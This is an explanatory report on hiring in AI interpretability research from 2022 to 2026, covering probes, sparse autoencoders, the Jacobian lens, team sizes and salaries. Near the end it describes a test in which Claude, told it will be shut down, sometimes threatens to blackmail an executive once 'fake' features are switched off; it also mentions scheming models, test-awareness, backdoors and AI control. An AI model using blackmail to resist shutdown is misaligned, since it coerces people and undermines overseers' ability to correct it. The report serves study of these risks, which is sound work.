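# Hiring in AI interpretability research, 2022 to 2026: growth, reversals and prospects for theorists

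## What interpretability researchers do and how demand for them can be measured

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A training process adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good. Because engineers do not write the rules by hand, nobody can simply look up why the network answers as it does. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of the field belongs to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A model might behave well in every test for the wrong reasons, and examining its internal workings may be the only way to tell.

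The field was tiny in 2022, but by 2025 it had hundreds of contributors, with paid jobs at AI companies, non-profits, universities and start-ups. Growth was uneven, as two early employers left the field and a leading team turned away from the method it had worked on most. People considering training for this work, especially those from mathematics, need to know how many jobs there are, but that number is much harder to find than the number of people who want one.

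### The work and its tools

Interpretability researchers spend most of their working week on experiments. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as a model's refusal to help with fraud, runs the model on a few hundred prompts, saves the numbers it computes along the way and plots them until something looks odd. The researcher then forms a hunch about which component is responsible and tests it by switching the component off to see whether the behaviour disappears. Often the hunch is only half right, and the researcher repeats the process. Researchers also write a lot of Python, do some reading and attend a regular meeting where colleagues look for flaws in the results.

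*Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a fair picture of the daily work. In one note, Jack Lindsey zeroed or doubled each of the internal features the team had extracted from a small language model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. He compared the effect with that of other changes of similar size. The features mattered more than chance would predict, though he called the result preliminary. Another note deals only with engineering, such as batch sizes, learning rates and how to initialise a matrix. The team was pleased with any change that reliably cut its training error by 1 per cent.

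Suppose someone types to a language model, "Help me write a message that tricks an old man into giving me his bank password." The model splits the text into short pieces and computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each piece at each of its many layers. These numbers are called activations. They probably contain information about the writer's intent, but no single number is labeled "fraud".

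A linear probe is the least demanding way to look for it. The researcher collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations for each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. In a simplified example with three activations instead of thousands, the fraud request produces activations (2, −1, 0.5), and fitting produces weights (1.5, −1, 0) and an offset of −2. The score is 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.88 that the request is harmful. A similar but harmless request, "Help me write a message reminding an old man to change his bank password", might produce activations (0.5, 1, 0.5), which give a score of −2.25 and a probability of about 0.10.

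The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it detects only what its labels cover. It may also be detecting only the word "tricks" and not intent, so a careful researcher would test it on a leaflet warning pensioners about fraud.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large stock. In a slightly simplified notation, the version that Anthropic described works like this, where x is the list of activations, f the list of feature strengths and x̂ the reconstruction:

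f = ReLU(E·x + a)

x̂ = D·f + b

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ fᵢ·|Dᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features stay off. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to make the average loss small. The loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, and the researcher sets the balance between the two penalties with λ. Raising λ gives a shorter description, which is easier to read but leaves more out. In one of Anthropic's small test models, with 131,072 features available, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 82 to 9, while the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

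Given the fraud request, an SAE might activate a few dozen features. The researcher reads other texts that activate the same features and tries to name each one, such as banking, old age or perhaps deceiving someone. If a deception feature exists, it can serve as an alarm. An SAE is useful because it may reveal something nobody thought to label. But it takes far more compute to train than a probe, and it may not have the feature the researcher needs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks.

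### Different aims, different mathematicians

Researchers who use the same tools can disagree about the goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the ambitious goal of specifying a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program). Pragmatic interpretability starts from a concrete safety problem instead. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of who is working on what, describes it as using light tools, such as probes and steering (changing activations to alter the output), and checking progress on test tasks.

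A pragmatic researcher studying the fraud request would train a probe, count how many harmful requests it misses, and stop there if the number is low enough. An ambitious one would want to explain every step of the computation that leads from the request to the refusal. Such an explanation might predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, which a probe trained on known cases is not guaranteed to do. But models may be too large and messy for anyone to finish the explanation before it is needed. The dispute matters for jobs because a pragmatic team can show an employer results within months, while ambitious work needs a funder willing to wait.

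Theorists and experimenters both use mathematics. For hiring purposes, a theorist is someone whose main output is definitions, proofs or derivations. They might define what a "feature" is and prove under which conditions an SAE recovers the true features. A mathematically trained experimenter may hold the same doctorate but spends the week running models, and uses linear algebra to design a better test or to see why a plot looks wrong. An employer that asks for "strong mathematics" may well want the experimenter, so growth in interpretability posts is weak evidence of growth in posts for theorists.

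### What counts as demand

Hiring demand means the paid positions that employers fill or try to fill. No public register records these positions, so anyone tracking demand has to use indirect measures.

Job vacancies are the most direct measure of demand, but they are easy to misread. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and some companies leave a general listing open all year. Companies' hiring plans also change. In April 2024, Anthropic said it expected to keep growing its interpretability team substantially into 2025, but added that this was only its present expectation.

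Headcount is a more reliable measure because it counts paid employees. It responds slowly, though, and a team can stop recruiting a year before its size shows it. A steady total can also hide openings for applicants when a team is replacing people who leave. Headcount also depends on how employers are labeled. If a company has one interpretability team and ten other safety teams, a spreadsheet can list it as an interpretability employer and count all its safety staff.

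Demand can also be measured by the number of places fellowships offer and the number of mentors they accept. The main example is MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. A place is paid work for a few months, usually funded by a donor rather than a future employer, so the number of places can grow without any growth in permanent jobs. The number of mentors reflects how many established researchers are willing to supervise newcomers in a given speciality and how many of them the programme wants, but a mentor may have no power to hire anyone.

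Unlike most of the other measures, money raised gives some indication of future hiring. An outsider can infer from an investment round that a start-up will be able to pay people next year, but not how much of the money will go on computing power, or whether the new staff will do research or sell a product.

The number of applicants, often the figure that programmes publicise most, does not measure employers' demand for researchers. Suppose a fellowship receives 1,000 applications for 30 places, an acceptance rate of 3 per cent, and all the employers in the speciality together have six openings in the year the fellows finish. Even if every opening goes to a fellow, 24 of the 30 must look elsewhere. If a popular podcast recommends the field the next year and 2,000 people apply, the acceptance rate falls to 1.5 per cent even if the number of openings stays at six.

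A programme can also attract few applicants when employers' demand for its graduates is high. With 40 applicants for 30 places, it would look unpopular, but if employers had 60 openings, every graduate could choose between offers. Applicant totals also count the same person once for each programme they apply to. The 30 places do show some demand, since a funder has paid for them, but it is demand for 30 fellows and would be the same with 100 applicants.

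### How many people work in the field

There is no good headcount of interpretability researchers for 2022. The closest substitute is a list of employers in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, an overview that the AI safety company Conjecture published that year. It named Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, along with "numerous academic and independent researchers", but did not say how many.

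Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, after hiring ten in 2023 and more in the first months of 2024. If nobody left, it had seven members or fewer at the end of 2022. Five teams of that size would total about 35 people, so a few dozen paid staff is a fair guess for 2022, though the other four teams may have been larger or smaller.

The same notes from Anthropic contain the first usable estimate for the field, "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability as of April 2024. The team did not explain how it reached this number, but it knew most of its peers, which makes the estimate more credible. The estimate covers jobs in only one branch of interpretability, so it probably excludes doctoral students and people working in other branches.

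*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists staff by organisation for September 2025. It estimates that technical AI safety as a whole had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one), up from about 300 in 2022. The ten organisations it labels "Interpretability" have 122 in total. Anthropic has 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15, David Bau's academic group 12 and Timaeus, which studies how structure forms during training, 8. Five smaller groups share the other 18. Six of the ten organisations date only from 2024, and they have 57 of the 122 posts, nearly half.

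The list's compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Each organisation gets a single label, which can make the interpretability count too low or too high. Google DeepMind's 30 people and OpenAI's 15 are counted in other categories although both companies have interpretability teams, while Anthropic's 40 may include safety staff who do other work. In the comments, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said it had about 18 people rather than the 10 listed and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The total for the whole field is probably too low, but it is hard to say whether the count for interpretability is too low or too high.

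Arb Research counted by line of work instead of by employer and got much bigger numbers: 100 to 200 full-time equivalents on reverse engineering, 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, 50 to 100 on monitoring concepts inside models, and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. All the entries under interpretability add up to between 380 and 930, but that sum is not a reliable headcount because some people appear under several entries. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, appears under five, and the lists of names for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability are identical. The reviewers worked from public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

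Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, spoke of "hundreds of people" contributing to a project that had been quite small four years earlier. He was not giving a count, but his description fits the other figures if "contributing" includes students, fellows and part-timers. The most plausible estimate for 2025 is 100 to 200 full-time jobs at dedicated teams, with several hundred people involved in some way. Paid posts would then have at least tripled since 2022, while technical AI safety as a whole doubled. The 2022 figure is too uncertain to support a more exact growth estimate, and both detailed counts stop in 2025.

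### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- 2022: Five organisations work on mechanistic interpretability. Redwood Research, which later leaves the field, recruits for a large winter research programme.
- 2023: Apollo Research, another employer that later gives up interpretability, opens, as does Timaeus. Anthropic's interpretability team hires ten people.
- 2024: Anthropic's team reaches 17. Goodfire and Transluce open.
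- 2025: Google DeepMind's team lowers the priority of sparse autoencoders and publishes its case for pragmatic interpretability.
- 2026: Nanda's stream at MATS, his set of places within the fellowship, begins a twelve-week research phase in January.

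## Redwood Research and Apollo Research: two employers that left interpretability

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, which opened in London, both hired people for interpretability research and later stopped doing it. Redwood's leaders have explained their decision at length. Apollo appears never to have published its reasons, so explaining its decision takes more guesswork.

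### Redwood's winter programme

Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021. Anthropic had shared some unpublished work on how language models work internally, and the subject looked promising. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, also thought it suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt review what followed and criticize themselves unusually harshly.

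By autumn 2022 Redwood had two results it wanted to build on. One explained how GPT-2-small, an early language model, completes a sentence like "Ann and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". The other was causal scrubbing, a way to test such explanations. To test an explanation in which only certain components matter, the researcher replaces all other activations with ones from other sentences. If the model stops predicting "Ann", the explanation has left something out. The test can reject an explanation but cannot confirm one. Redwood thought causal scrubbing would make the work of many newcomers much quicker to check.

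That October, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a research program* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited people to Berkeley for the winter. Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 participants, most of them for December, January or both, and wanted each to stay at least a month. It would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time, but it did not state the amount in the post, and one commenter asked for even an approximate range.

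Applicants needed basic Python, one of the standard numerical libraries and linear algebra, but no experience of interpretability. Redwood was keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology, and said the core skill was "rigorous curiosity". Some of its techniques had links to Feynman diagrams, a tool from particle physics, but participants could choose how much of the harder mathematics to take on. A mathematician could have got in, but would have spent the month running experiments.

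The first week was a course in which participants would learn Redwood's software on Monday and spend the next four days replicating its earlier results, including the one about names. They would then work in small groups, each trying to explain some behaviour of a small model, most likely GPT-2-small, and testing the explanation with causal scrubbing. Redwood staff would direct the work by default, so participants didn't need to bring a research plan.

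REMIX offered little lasting employment, although it looks like a burst of hiring. If everyone had stayed for only the minimum month, 30 to 50 people would together have done about as much work as three or four permanent employees do in a year. Redwood said only that it "might want to hire" those who produced valuable research. It later wrote that REMIX had run "for the first time" that winter, but no second round appears to have followed.

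### Why Redwood stopped

Shlegeris had already raised some of the doubts in the call for applicants. He warned that Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain, like someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He suspected that models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations. He still thought the research would probably be worthwhile, but admitted that Redwood was also running REMIX partly to train people and practise managing a large project.

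Two lines of work added to the doubts. One was Redwood's use of causal scrubbing to score explanations that researchers had published or proposed over the years. The scores were poor, which shook Shlegeris because he had believed that some of these explanations were good.

Ryan Greenblatt, meanwhile, had been trying to find out how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He studied this choice because it accounts for a fairly large share of a small model's errors, not because it looked easy. He read a lot of web text and found many rules of thumb. Individual words pushed the prediction one way or the other, pairs of words corrected the result, and capital letters changed how much weight a word got. He found no short way to describe them all, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

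In December 2022, during a week's break in REMIX, Shlegeris reconsidered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became much more pessimistic about it. Greenblatt remembers the pessimism setting in before the programme started. That seems inconsistent with Redwood's October call, which still ranked the field among the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover. Both men were recalling events from years earlier and may have the order slightly wrong. On either account, Redwood had begun to lose confidence in the field before it finished teaching it to the people who had come to Berkeley for REMIX.

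The leaders also asked which safety problems could be solved only by looking inside a model. For most of the uses they considered, they found an easier method that did not require an explanation a person could understand. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by an outside critic, similarly argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

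Redwood left interpretability gradually. In the first half of 2023 it looked for problems where access to a model's internals should give researchers an advantage. In one project, which tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), simple methods beat sophisticated ones. By late 2023 Redwood was promoting a different field, AI control.

It is debatable how far this applies to interpretability in general. Greenblatt blames many of the failures on Redwood's inexperience; for example, it built elaborate infrastructure before trying something simple. He also notes that findings from tiny models may not carry over to large ones. Shlegeris now regrets choosing a field to fit his mathematical strengths. He says that inventing concepts was "absolutely not the most relevant skill set" and that Redwood should have run many basic experiments first. This is one employer's experience,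 but it should worry anyone who hopes to enter the field mainly on mathematical ability.

### Apollo's interpretability group

Apollo Research opened in May 2023, a few months after REMIX ended, to detect AI systems that deceive people about their aims. Interpretability was half of its plan from the start. One group would run behavioural evaluations, which test what a model does, and the other would develop ways to read what happens inside it. The founders listed eight starting members, including one who had already left and one who had not yet joined. They did not think interpretability was ready for the most advanced models, and they planned to "fail fast" so that they could either put more work into their methods or drop them.

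That August, Apollo Research advertised jobs in both groups. It aimed to make one to three offers in interpretability and two to four in evaluations, depending on funding and fit. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey, a co-founder.

After a year, Apollo as a whole had grown from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents. But Apollo Research (2024) reported mostly negative results for its main new method, the Local Interaction Basis, which was meant to find features that affect the model's computation and interact with few others. The team had tried the method on large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months, for fear of helping others build more powerful AI, and so missed outside criticism. Because money was short, Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match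 the salaries candidates expected, and some took jobs in industry.

Even so, Apollo's leaders still wanted to grow the interpretability team at the end of 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described three interpretability projects. The most ambitious, parameter decomposition, tried to split a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, into simple parts that each do one job, but it had so far given encouraging results only in toy models. Another project used probes to detect when language models were deceiving people. The third was a proposal, commissioned by a large donor, for a programme to support the whole field. Apollo had enough money for about nine months and was looking for a large funder for its interpretability work.

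Apollo's interpretability group was small, with a rough estimate of six researchers and engineers in January 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists six people from Apollo. The estimate leaves out one of them, who now works there on policy, and adds Braun, the lead engineer.

The group closed some time between then and the spring of 2026. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing aims of their own), for monitoring coding agents and for governance, but none for interpretability. Evaluations are now Apollo's "second priority", behind research on how scheming arises, and it also sells monitoring software. In November 2026, Apollo announced that it had begun a pilot that places six evaluators at OpenAI.

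Funding is the most likely reason for the team's closure, though the evidence is indirect. In 2024 governments and AI companies were already paying Apollo for some of its work, and the contracts it described were for testing models. Its interpretability plans depended on a donor. Without one, Apollo's leaders would have had to fund six people's long-term research with money they could spend on work that had paying customers. Sharkey may also have left first and taken the research agenda with him, which would have left Apollo with less of a team to close.

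### Where the jobs went

Sharkey went to Goodfire, the interpretability start-up that has since announced raising $150 million in a single round. He leads a team there that works on parameter decomposition, the method he had been developing at Apollo. He worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture before he co-founded Apollo, according to his MATS profile, *Lee Sharkey*. Of these three interpretability employers, two were hiring in the field in 2022 or 2023, and one has since dropped it.

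Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on parameter decomposition and deception probes at Apollo, moved to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. He stayed there until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. Apollo's staff page no longer lists Bushnaq or Braun, and it is unclear whether they followed Sharkey to Goodfire.

These two researchers, at least, continued the work at other employers. Apollo lost about six interpretability posts, including theirs, even though it now lists more than 35 staff, over twice its size in May 2024. A count of all safety jobs would therefore show growth at Apollo and miss the loss of interpretability posts.

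Redwood's leaders kept their jobs but moved from interpretability to other research. Several staff had left by early 2023, so some of the posts probably disappeared altogether. The REMIX places were temporary and would have ended even if Redwood had stayed enthusiastic about interpretability.

Redwood worked on interpretability for about a year and a half, counting the experiments of early 2023, and Apollo for at least 20 months. A doctoral student who began training for either team when it started would still have been studying when it closed. Redwood changed its strategy because of its research results, and its leaders do not mention a lack of money in their account. Apollo's results were mixed, but its leaders still wanted to expand a year and a half in, so money or a later change of strategy is a better explanation than disappointment with the research.

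### Was leaving a mistake?

Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood overcorrected and now avoids ambitious research that would plainly matter if it worked. He thinks AI safety as a whole does too little research of that kind. But he does not want the old programme back. One of the projects he favours is a decoder for models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of readable text, and it would not require tracing every step of the computation.

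Shlegeris thinks Redwood should never have gone into interpretability. He believes an organisation that is good at planning for hurried companies and limited resources gains little from a project that pays off only if it succeeds almost completely. Greenblatt broadly agrees, and points to Anthropic's exercises in which researchers look for a hidden flaw in a model. In the cases he knew of, researchers could find the flaw by noticing which individual features were active, without a detailed explanation.

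The case against Apollo's exit is stronger, because its original reason for having an interpretability team has, if anything, become more pressing. Most of this case comes from Apollo's founders. In 2023 they expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so that evaluators would eventually have to look inside the models. Three years later Apollo was warning that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

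The interpretability tools Apollo needed did not yet work well enough. Its probes were useful as an extra safeguard but not reliable enough to use alone, and parameter decomposition was years from being able to check a leading model, if it ever could. A small organisation could reasonably leave that research to one with more money. But Apollo had argued in December 2024 that the field needed a group outside the leading AI companies to develop new methods and look for flaws in existing ones. Goodfire now does some of that work, though it also has to satisfy investors.

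## Anthropic and OpenAI: the growth of in-house teams

While Redwood and Apollo were giving up interpretability, Anthropic was building what appears to be the largest team in the field. It was still recruiting in 2026, mostly engineers. OpenAI also has an interpretability team, which is probably much smaller, though the company has published little about the team's size.

### From about seven people to more than fifty

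Chris Olah studied image-recognition models at Google and then at OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team. He and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, which opened in 2021. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that they made interpretability central to the new company and shifted its focus from image models to language models. In 2021 the group worked out some of the basic mathematics and wrote the software it needed. Anthropic does not seem to have published a headcount for its first two years, so the count here starts from the rough estimate of seven people at the end of 2022.

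The team then grew faster than Anthropic had planned. In July 2023 the company first advertised for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, expecting to hire a few people over two or three months and then probably slow down "while the team settles". It hired ten that year. By April 2024 the team had three subteams, and Anthropic was advertising for a *Team Manager, Interpretability* to run recruitment through "a period of significant expansion". It was also starting a small working group with the staff who train Claude, to design models that would be easier to interpret.

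Anthropic appears not to have published a count since that month's figure of 17. The best later figure, 40 people, comes from the September 2025 list of safety organisations and may be too high.

Author counts are a poor measure of the size of Anthropic's interpretability team. Thirteen people signed notes in the team's April 2024 update, so counting names would have missed nearly a quarter of its members. A count can also be too high. The June 2026 update includes work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose participants hold temporary places, and large papers often list colleagues from other teams.

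Job advertisements suggest that the team has kept growing. In January 2026 Anthropic had no openings for managers, but in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* it told candidates that it was "actively growing" its numbers of engineers and scientists. Olah also said on social media that he wanted about ten research engineers, according to Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*. The report is undated but probably from early 2026, and a trading site is not an ideal source for hiring news. In August, a job board listed an Anthropic opening for an early member of a new infrastructure group within the team.

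If the 2025 figure is roughly right and Anthropic filled most of these posts, the team had between 50 and 80 people in late 2026. This is a guess and could easily be too low.

### A smaller share of a much larger company

Anthropic as a whole grew far faster. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that it began 2023 with 85 employees and had 300 by late that year. Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, gives about 950 for November 2024 and 1,097 for some point in 2025. The total was about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the company's registration filing, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

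| Date | Interpretability team | All Anthropic staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | about 7 | 85 | 8% |
| End of 2023 | about 15 | 300 | 5% |
| 2025 | about 40 | about 1,100 | 4% or less |
| Autumn 2026 | 50 to 80 | 5,300 | 1 to 1.5% |

All the team figures in the table are estimates, but there is little doubt that interpretability's share has fallen. To have kept its 8 per cent share, the team would now need more than 400 people, over three times the combined staff of all ten dedicated interpretability organisations in the 2025 list.

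The falling share mostly reflects how much Anthropic has hired for everything else. The team itself still grew perhaps seven- to elevenfold in under four years. It also costs little by the company's standards. Eighty people at the highest salary Anthropic advertises for its engineers would cost about $22 million per half-year, while the company's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. Staff shares would add a good deal to the $22 million, but the shortage of money that probably closed Apollo's group is unlikely to threaten this team.

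Computing power may be a tighter limit. The team trains some of its tools across thousands of chips, according to Anthropic's April 2026 job advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. Anthropic could instead use those chips to train Claude or run it for paying customers. The company does not publish how much of its computing power the team gets, so outsiders cannot tell whether that share has fallen as well.

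### Why Anthropic pays for it

Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of Anthropic's reasons for doing interpretability research. His main argument is the familiar safety argument that testing a model from the outside can miss harmful behaviour, especially deception. He compares testing a model for deceit to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

He instead wants something like an MRI scan for models. Developers would scan a model for signs of lying, power-seeking or weaknesses that users could exploit, retrain it, and scan it again. His best evidence that this might work was an exercise in which one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and the searchers knew there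 was something to look for.

Companies also have a commercial reason to invest in interpretability. Lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they cannot use opaque models for those decisions. Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in such industries, and advised competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more themselves. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" and also investing in interpretability start-ups.

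The essay gives Anthropic's goal for interpretability, which was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable MRI for even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

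Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to the 2027 goal, because Amodei did not define "most" or list the problems. The public evidence suggests that the tools sometimes catch things other methods miss, which is well short of reliably catching most problems. Missing the target would not necessarily lead to job cuts, because the longer forecast gives the company a reason to continue the work. But a deadline favours people who can make tools work on current models over people whose theories might be useful in ten years.

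### Two methods from 2026

Anthropic had new results to justify the spending. In May 2026 it introduced natural language autoencoders, which it says train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Somebody has to name the features that a sparse autoencoder produces, whereas the new method's output is already in words. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, so a good description should contain enough information to recover the activations it describes. A language model can write a plausible account of almost anything, and the need to rebuild the activations only partly guards against this. Invented details should make rebuilding harder, but a description could help with it and still mislead the reader. Researchers would be wise to treat each description as a hunch and test it, for example by changing the activations and checking whether the model's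 behaviour changes as the text implies.

The Jacobian lens, which followed in July, also produces words, but it gets them from calculus. Let h be the activations at some layer. A small change in h alters the activations at the last layer, and the Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number there changes in response to each number in h. For the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers averaged this matrix over one thousand prompts and over the current and later positions in the text:

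J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next words. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt, so the highest scores belong to words that these activations generally make the model more likely to output, now or later.

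When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" shows up in the lens partway through the model's layers, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that only a few dozen such concepts are active at once and that they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

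The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised systems at once. The comparison may be too generous, because in the theory the broadcast depends on signals that loop back through the brain, while in Claude it happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last. The researchers accept this difference but claim only similar functions, not the same architecture. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. For safety work, the practical limits matter more. The basic lens covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

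The lens has already been useful in testing. In one well-known scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and has the means to blackmail him. It never blackmailed him, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers switched off patterns of that kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Apollo's founders had something close to this in mind in 2023 when they predicted that behavioural tests would stop being enough. The result came three years later from a company with thousands of employees, using a method quite unlike the ones Apollo was developing.

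The older methods remain in use alongside the new ones. Google DeepMind's team turned away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, but Anthropic still described them as a valuable tool in its June 2026 notes.

### What the vacancies ask for

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its safety audits of new models, which has changed the jobs more than any single discovery. The change began earlier, with superposition, the tendency of networks to store more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In an April 2024 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the company described superposition as no longer an open research question but "primarily an engineering challenge".

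That was optimistic as science, but it was a good forecast of whom the company would hire. In January 2026, Anthropic asked applicants for its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* role to have at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience of empirical AI research. By April it had dropped the research requirement, telling applicants that "no research experience is required!" It explained that engineering had become a bottleneck and that the audits came with "real deadlines". The work included moving petabytes of activations and building systems that can alter a model's activations while it runs.

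The team also changed how it described its purpose. In January Anthropic was still telling candidates at length about superposition and how a network's parameters map to algorithms. By August, in the advertisement for its new infrastructure group, Anthropic said the team "applies our best techniques to keep frontier AI safe". The group's job is to give researchers secure access to the most advanced models without slowing the researchers down. More of Anthropic's new jobs involve pragmatic work, though it has not given up its ambitious aims.

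The scientist's job hardly changed between Anthropic's 2023 vacancy and its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* vacancy of January 2026. In both, the company asks for a strong research record in any field, some work on interpretability, and Python. Everyone on the team writes code and runs experiments. The 2026 vacancy adds one duty, creating and analysing features and circuits, which are chains of features that carry out a computation. It is for San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates, while the 2023 vacancy also offered London, New York and Seattle.

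Neither version mentions mathematics, but mathematicians are eligible because "any field" includes theirs. In 2023 most of the team had come from other careers, including mathematics and physics. The Jacobian lens needs little more than multivariable calculus and linear algebra, and most of the work was experimental. A mathematician who has replicated a published result and enjoys that kind of work could reasonably apply. However, no job advertised here consists mainly of writing proofs, and a recent doctoral graduate would rarely have the years of software experience that the engineering posts require.

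| Anthropic post | Date | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | July 2023 to April 2024 | $280,000 to $600,000 |
| Team manager | April 2024 | $320,000 to $485,000 |
| Research scientist | January 2026 | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| Research engineer | January and April 2026 | $315,000 to $560,000 |
| Research manager (no opening) | January 2026 | $340,000 to $425,000 |

Engineers and scientists now have the same advertised salary range, and both can earn more than managers. Since 2023, the bottom of the scientists' range has risen by $35,000 and the top has fallen by $40,000.

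Anthropic pays its employees in stock as well as salary. After the company listed its shares in November 2026, employees held stock worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages nearly $44 million each, though early staff presumably hold most of it and new hires are unlikely to receive anything similar. Some of the early interpretability researchers can probably afford to stop working. If they leave, Anthropic will need to replace them even if the team isn't growing.

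### OpenAI's smaller team

OpenAI had an interpretability team, led by Olah, before Anthropic existed. The company continued the work after he left. In 2024 it published *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a few weeks after Anthropic announced a similar result for Claude, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

OpenAI does not seem to have said how many of its staff work on interpretability. If the September 2025 list is right that it had 15 technical safety staff of all kinds, its interpretability team had fewer than 15 people and was perhaps a quarter the size of Anthropic's. The list probably undercounts OpenAI's staff, but it would have to be badly wrong for the two teams to be the same size.

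Evidence about current hiring is also thin. In May 2026 a job board listed OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* as open. The job was to develop and carry out a research plan in mechanistic interpretability, on a team that also tries to build models whose internal representations are easier to understand. OpenAI wanted a strong background in engineering and "quantitative reasoning", the closest thing to a mathematics requirement in either company's advertisements. Another copy of the advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher*, also lists a doctorate or research experience in computer science or a related field, and at least two years of research engineering. These requirements make the job harder for someone from pure mathematics to get than Anthropic's scientist post.

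The second copy gives a salary of $380,000 to $500,000. In December 2025 a job board listed the same role at $310,000 to $460,000, so the minimum rose by more than a fifth in about five months. OpenAI may have been struggling to fill the post, or it may have raised salaries across the company.

By June 2026 the link to the vacancy on OpenAI's site led only to a general list of 886 jobs at the company. The post had probably closed, because OpenAI had either filled it or stopped looking. For anyone who finds the advertisement on a job board, it is worth checking the company's site before applying.

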